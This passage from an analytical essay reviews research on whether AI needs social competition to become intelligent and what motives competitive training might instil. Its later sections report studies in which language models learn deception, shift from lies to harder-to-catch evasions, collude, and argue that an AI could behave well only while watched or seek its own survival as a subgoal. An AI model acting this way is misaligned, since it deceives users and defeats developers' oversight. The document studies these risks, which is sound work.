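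They also argue that large models aren't intelligent agents. People and other animals perceive a changing world, revise their ideas about it and form new goals. Cultural technologies pass on what such agents discover, but they would be useless if nobody discovered anything. In early 2025, Farrell and colleagues thought that AI systems were very far from having these abilities and that making large models bigger would not help. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper that builds on theirs, calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

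That position is harder to defend now, at least as a claim about what the models can do. An agent that completes a three-hour research task has to notice when its program fails, work out why and try something else. The results on inventing training methods and learning from experience fit the position better, since they suggest that models are better at using people's discoveries than at making their own. Farrell and colleagues also see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't acquire the missing abilities, so they don't claim that AI has to live through what human ancestors did.

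Whether language models inherited the ancestral environment depends on what it means to need a condition. A learner may have to live through the condition, or it may only need data that the condition produced in the past. For example, people took generations to develop the long procedure that makes bitter manioc safe to eat, but a newcomer can read it and follow it right away.

Language models are strong evidence that a learner doesn't have to live through the ancestral conditions to become broadly capable. Their training included no hunger, predators, mates or childhood. Developers use feedback from people, which is a social condition of a sort. But the people who rate a model's answers judge it rather than compete with it, and GPT-3 had a wide range of abilities without such ratings.

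All the leading language models learned from human writing, so the evidence doesn't rule out that someone had to live through social competition and the ancestral environment before useful text could exist. If people could have become intelligent only through social competition, then the models' abilities also depend on it indirectly.

This indirect dependence matters less than it may seem to. It doesn't hinder AI developers, because the text already exists. Every human invention also depends on human evolution in this way. A pocket calculator exists only because people became intelligent, but that doesn't show that arithmetic requires an ancestral environment. The dependence also doesn't favour one account of human evolution over another. If the need to find food, rather than social competition, had made people intelligent, they would still have written the books, and models could still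 have learned from them.

Useful training data doesn't have to come from a society like ours. A chemist who could measure cyanide could work out, without a tradition to copy, how long to soak manioc. AlphaZero generated its own chess games and learned more from them than people had learned in centuries, though only about chess. Whether a system could generate data that led to general intelligence in this way is still an open question, and evidence from language models can't settle it.

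The reply would be more informative if it specified which part of the text produces general ability. It might be arguments, in which people answer one another's objections, or it might be code or explanations of how physical things work. Developers could test this by training two identical networks on equal amounts of text, one without conversation and argument and the other without technical writing. If the first network were much worse at unfamiliar problems of every kind, the social content of the text would matter in its own right. The text would be hard to filter, because even a textbook author working alone often answers objections that readers might raise.

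### Conversations inside a single model

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, provide some evidence about the role of conversation and argument. They claim that reasoning models do better partly because their written reasoning resembles a discussion among several people. James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas co-wrote the paper, and Evans also co-wrote the paper with Farrell, so these papers are not independent evidence for the social view.

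Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They gave the same problems to four models without the same training in reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which are the closest relatives of the two reasoning models. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then looked for four signs of conversation in the written reasoning:

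- asking a question and answering it;
- shifting to a different viewpoint or approach;
- conflict between viewpoints, as in "Wait, that can't be right";
- reconciling the conflicting views.

The comparison adjusted for the length of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer a question, and 21.3 points more likely to shift viewpoint. Kim and colleagues don't report an increase in conflict between viewpoints for DeepSeek-R1, but QwQ-32B showed more of all four behaviours than the related model. Conversational reasoning was also more common on harder problems. In one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions. DeepSeek-V3 didn't correct itself on the same problem and got it wrong.

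Better models showed more conversation, and Kim and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the conversation made them better. They used a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and a tool that separates a network's internal activity into 32,768 features, each of which tends to become active in a recognisable kind of text. They chose a feature that marks surprise or realisation, as in "Oh!", and that appeared in conversation about 66% of the time. Then they strengthened or weakened it while the model did arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

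Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. It also increased all four conversational behaviours, and the model checked its results and abandoned failed approaches more often. This is good evidence that the feature affects how well the model reasons, but weaker evidence that the improvement comes from conversation, because people also say "Oh!" or "Wait" when they spot a mistake while working alone.

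Two other results of the experiment support the same conclusion. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the 27.7-point gain came from something specific to the surprise feature. Weakening the surprise feature reduced all four conversational behaviours but lowered accuracy only from 27.1% to 23.8%, a smaller drop than we would expect if the model relied heavily on talking to itself.

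In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58% over 250 training steps. The reward depended only on a correct answer and the right format, but the model's reasoning increasingly included self-questioning and self-contradiction. By step 120, the reasoning contained two recognisable characters who referred to themselves as "we". One tried out solutions, and the other considered whether the puzzle was solvable.

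Before reinforcement learning, some models were trained to imitate worked solutions written as dialogues, and others to imitate solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 38% accuracy with dialogues and 28% with monologues. The difference was larger for another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which reached 40% after 150 steps with dialogues and levelled off at about 18% with monologues. A Qwen model that skipped the imitation stage eventually caught up with the one that had imitated dialogues, and it became more conversational along the way.

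The Llama result is the best evidence that dialogue is useful, because the problems and answers were the same in both groups. But a dialogue between a proposer and a critic probably contains more checking than a direct solution, so a monologue with as many corrections would be a fairer comparison.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models through conversation, acknowledges another explanation for the greater accuracy of reasoning models. A model that writes more before answering does more computation, which may help whether or not the writing looks like a discussion. In the first experiment, reasoning models were more conversational even after adjusting for length, but this doesn't show that conversation explains their greater accuracy. *Position* also mentions methods that move reasoning steps into the network's internal activity, where there is no readable dialogue. If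 these methods work as well as written reasoning, models don't need to reason in the form of a conversation.

Evans and colleagues interpret these experiments as models rediscovering that robust reasoning is a social process, even within one mind. It seems at least as likely that the models picked up the habit from text. Before they were given the puzzles, they had all learned from human writing, which is full of debates, interviews and people correcting themselves. Reinforcement learning makes a model repeat whatever has led to correct answers, so if it sometimes writes "But what if we tried negative numbers?" and then finds the solution, it will write such things more often. To show that good reasoning has to be social, researchers would have to train a model on text without conversations and find that it either invented something like them or failed to reason well.

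A model might not need companions or rivals even if dialogue turned out to be essential. All the voices in its internal dialogue come from one network with one reward, so no voice is rewarded for defeating another. Mercier and Sperber's theory that reasoning evolved for argument would explain why human writing contains so many useful arguments. A model that learns this form of reasoning from text can use it alone.

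### More kinds of task, without rivals

Later research supports a different part of Ngo's view, that the choice of training tasks matters a great deal. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that better environments for reinforcement learning drove a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025. Such an environment might consist of a faulty program for the model to fix and tests that check the fix.

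Redwood Research estimated that an AI company could reasonably spend a billion dollars on environments, enough to buy a million of them at $1,000 each. It expected the improvements to continue an existing trend rather than cause a sudden jump. Such spending would make little sense if almost any environment were good enough. The figure is speculative, but it suggests that Ngo was right that developers would have to work on the environment.

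Variety seems especially valuable. Li and colleagues cite several papers from 2026 which found that adding new environments improves performance on other tasks more reliably than using more computing power on the same ones. In their own experiments, a small model gained most from added variety when the number of game families it learned from rose from four to eight. Adding more examples from the same games soon stopped helping. With all 29 families, the model's score rose from 57.0 to 62.3 by about 1,000 examples and then stayed flat.

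The model had no opponent in these comparisons, but it still gained more from variety than it later did from self-play, although the two gains came from different starting points. The examples also did not have to come from games between rivals, since imitating non-game reasoning produced almost the same average score (60.8) as imitating play in SPIRAL's three games (60.6).

Variety may help partly by giving the model practice in skills that the tests happen to require. Compared with those three games, the larger collection raised the model's mathematics score by 6.1 points but slightly lowered its scores on logic and spatial problems. Li and colleagues attribute the gain in mathematics to the arithmetic in many of the new betting and negotiation games. If that is the main reason, variety helps by covering more skills, and Ngo's worry about the tasks developers leave out still applies.

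Varied training environments may be getting easier to produce. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind turned to competing agents partly because building new environments by hand took so much work. In 2025 Redwood Research still thought AI systems would struggle to build good ones mostly by themselves. A year later, Li and colleagues had a language model write their new games. Developers may therefore no longer need rival agents just to give a learner new problems.

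## What motives such conditions might give an AI

Training conditions can shape what an AI tends to pursue as well as how capable it becomes. An AI that learned to reason by outwitting rivals might also learn to treat people as rivals. "Motive" here means any lasting tendency that steers behaviour across many situations, whether or not the AI feels anything.

### Deceit and kindness in the same groups

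Group life could have favoured both good and bad motives in human ancestors. Where rank brought food or mates, people who craved rank and lied well to get it would have left more children. But kindness could have spread too. A gene for helping full siblings can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses, because a sibling has a 50% chance of inheriting the same gene. Help for non-relatives can spread if they tend to return it. It then helps to care about partners, to resent unfair shares and to punish cheats, even when punishing a single cheat is hardly worth the trouble.

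Rivalry between groups may have added to this. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, drew on a theory that people became cooperative because they dealt with one another repeatedly and also faced rival groups. They ran a tournament of prisoner's dilemma games between teams of language models and found that rivalry between teams could make the models more cooperative. The models had learned from human writing, though, so they may have been imitating how people behave in teams.

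Ngo's 2019 list of open questions, *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, includes which features of the ancestral environment contributed most to human empathy and altruism. He also asked what their analogues are in AI training, and how developers could increase them. Nobody has a settled answer, but some analogues are easy to suggest:

| Condition of ancestral life | Motives it could favour | Possible analogue in training |
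|---|---|---|
| Living among relatives | Care for kin | Several copies of a model share one reward |
| Repeated dealings with the same people | Gratitude, fairness, punishment of cheats | Long games in which agents remember what others did |
| Freedom to choose partners | Concern for reputation | Agents or users decide whom to work with |
| Conflict between groups | Loyalty to insiders, hostility to outsiders | Team games |
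| Contests for rank and mates | Status-seeking, deceit | Games that only one side can win |

People evolved to care most about relatives and companions, so AI agents that learned to cooperate by living among other AI agents might care about one another and not about people.

### Would an AI want to dominate anyone?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that AI systems will have no drive to dominate. They think intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and among primates intelligence helped individuals gain rank and reproduce, so people came to associate intelligence with dominance. AI systems, they argue, never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct. As an example of intelligence without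 dominance, they cite female Asian elephants, which live in close groups without clear hierarchies, although the males fight over mates.

The elephants support the claim that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate by itself. But the conclusion also depends on natural selection being the only likely source of that drive, which is doubtful. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The example he had used in public was weak, because the chatbot had been told to pursue one goal no matter what and given information on how to copy itself to another server. His argument doesn't depend on that example, but it applies mainly to long-lasting goals. A system that only has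 to book a flight has no reason to keep running afterwards.

### Blind selection or breeding

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems are subject to natural selection. Selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many copies they leave. AI systems do all three, because companies copy and modify the successful ones and drop the rest. Hendrycks also argued that natural selection usually favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads something's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. If the first agent earns more, other companies will copy it. Kinship and reciprocity restrain selfishness in animals, but Hendrycks doubts that they would restrain AI systems that are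 unrelated to people and no longer need their help.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets Hendrycks's conditions for selection, yet it has produced many meek, obedient dogs, because people kill dogs that attack them or keep those dogs from breeding. Selection reliably favours selfishness only when nobody guides it, and so far people decide which AI systems get successors. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money would be very dangerous. They also warn that selection by people doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies may want AI systems that kill.

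Hendrycks's argument is weakest where it treats competition among companies as blind selection. Even blind selection doesn't always favour selfishness. In the artificial-life experiment by Jha and colleagues, programs that stole energy from others stayed rare although nobody selected against them.

Another problem with the breeding argument is that breeders can select only for what they notice. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A dog's viciousness usually shows in its behaviour, but an AI system that understands what its developers are looking for could choose to behave well only while they are watching. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. This is a fair answer to the claim that selection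 creates selfishness, but the first selfish tendency could come from Hinton's subgoals or from human writing, and breeding would then favour the systems that hid it best. Boudry and Friederich wouldn't call this natural selection, though they admit the distinction would be little comfort after a catastrophe.

### What competition rewards in practice

If customers notice dishonesty and avoid it, competition among companies should work like breeding for honesty. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models and simulated audiences. The models were told to stay truthful as they wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people compared two versions, and training made the model more likely to write like the winning one.

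El and Zou then checked both models' writing about new products, candidates and stories for five kinds of misleading or harmful content. The rate rose in nine of the ten comparisons, five for each model. The largest rise was in false claims in one model's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Misrepresentation in the other model's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Nobody set out to reward lying, but the audience's choices favoured it, which supports Hendrycks. However, most of the increases were small, and the models were tested only on the tasks they had trained on.

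In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six larger models bid against one another for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. After a session, each model reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions mentioned neither honesty nor deceit, the average share of a model's turns containing deception rose from 48% to 63%, and all six models won more often. Deceptive strategies developed in one scenario also worked in nine others.

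Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace. Their experiment can't show this, because each model rewrote its instructions only once and its weights never changed. The models had already made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before any rewriting, so competition didn't create the deceit. One model won every contract when guided to be honest, so lying wasn't the only way to win.

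### Training agents to cooperate

Competition for the same reward can also weaken cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on three two-player games. In one, the players divide coins worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Each player has only part of the information that determines who values the coins more, so they exchange messages before saying how many they want. Over many rounds, both do best if the player who values the coins more takes them all each round.

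With ordinary reinforcement learning, the models gave their information honestly and then demanded every coin. When paired with each other, these greedy models averaged 27.5 points each per round. Models rewarded for the pair's total averaged 49.9 points each when paired with each other, but only 17.5 when paired with a greedy model, which averaged 50.6.

Piche and colleagues got better results by building reciprocity into the training. Their method favours actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner when it has been doing badly. Models trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other and lost narrowly to greedy ones, by 26.2 to 30.0. They stopped cooperating with a partner that took too much and resumed when it behaved better, which closely resembles punishing cheats. However, two of the eight training runs still produced greedy models.

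Agents can also learn to cooperate without a special rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained small networks on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Networks that trained only against each other learned to defect. Networks learned to cooperate when half their games were against randomly chosen fixed strategies and they had to work out from play whom they were facing. When the researchers identified the opponent at the start, the networks learned to defect instead.

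Weis and colleagues explain that the networks learned to adjust quickly to a partner's behaviour by playing with varied partners. This made them open to pressure, and when two such networks pressed each other for better terms, both became more cooperative. Varied partners are therefore one possible answer to Ngo's question. But each network was still maximising its own reward, so it had learned that cooperation increased that reward, which is different from caring about a partner.

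### Honesty outside the game

There is little evidence on whether such training changes behaviour elsewhere. He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three games in which some players hide their roles. In one, two secret werewolves try to survive the votes of four villagers. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. It then played as one of the players and was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on whether its team won.

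He and colleagues then put the model through 290 conversations as an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product:

| Response | Before training | After imitation | After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partly misleading | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Outright false | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

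Reinforcement learning replaced many outright lies with evasions and left the share of truthful responses statistically unchanged. The model changed in a similar way when it played a hidden role. Between the imitation stage and step 240, statements it knew to be false fell from 13% to 7% of its speeches, while accusations against players it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. The model seems to have learned from the games to deceive in ways that are harder to catch, since other players can check a false statement against the record of the game but can't disprove a suspicion.

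The games may only have strengthened an existing habit. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) reports 1,100 games of Among Us, another hidden-role game, in which language models already preferred equivocation to outright lies, though it rarely helped them win. Milkowski and colleagues also had no comparison group given the same amount of reinforcement learning on solitary tasks.

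That comparison matters because training without rivals can also change a model's behaviour outside the tasks it was trained on. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice in a single field made models behave badly in general, and that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks became more deceptive. Such effects may be easy to reverse. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to stop the misbehaviour of a model that had been trained on insecure code.

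Training against a rival can also make a model safer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker learned to provoke harmful answers while a defender learned to refuse to give them. The defender did better on unfamiliar tests than a defender trained alone against a fixed set of attacks. The developers had chosen a contest in which the defender won by being harmless.

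Agents may behave worse together even if they never trained together. *When Agents Collude* (2026) tested seven models under pressure to misbehave and asked follow-up questions about what they had done. Single agents kept up a deception in 31% of cases, and agents working together in 62%. After training intended to make the models honest, the rates fell to 6% and 15%.

### Motives learned from text

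A model can pick up human social motives without competing against anyone. To predict how a story about a jealous colleague continues, it has to learn what jealousy makes people do. Human writing is full of people who lie to get ahead, forgive their friends and punish cheats. Natural selection acted on the ancestors of everyone who wrote the model's training text, though never on the model itself. Zador and LeCun considered only whether AI systems had evolved, which leaves a serious gap in their argument.

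In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show how much text alone can change a model. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI, and the training involved no game or rival. The documents for each copy described the same 1,625 situations, but one set portrayed users as mostly trying to help others and another portrayed them as mostly trying to exploit others.

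The copies then played a game in which a player with $10 sends some of it to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. When the partner was a person with a record of exploiting others in ten earlier exchanges, the model that had read about exploitative users sent $0.08. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, so its distrust was specific to people. The model that had read about helpful users sent $4.30 with the person and $5.40 with the device. With a second base model, the distrustful version showed a smaller gap, sending $1.50 with the person and $3.50 with the device.

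The distrustful model also behaved badly. Kumar and colleagues put one copy in each of 15 groups of five agents that shared a limited resource. Every group used up the resource within 12 simulated months, and in every group the distrustful agent privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. The documents had described exploitation by people, not by AI systems.

Qwen3-32B was already pretrained, so the experiment shows that text can shift a model's social tendencies, but not that text can create them. Ngo also asks which features of present-day culture make people altruistic and how developers could reproduce them in training. Choosing a model's training text is one way to try, but later training can undo the effect. All the language models that Piche and colleagues trained on the prisoner's dilemma at first cooperated at least some of the time, but ordinary reinforcement learning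 pushed them all towards defecting.
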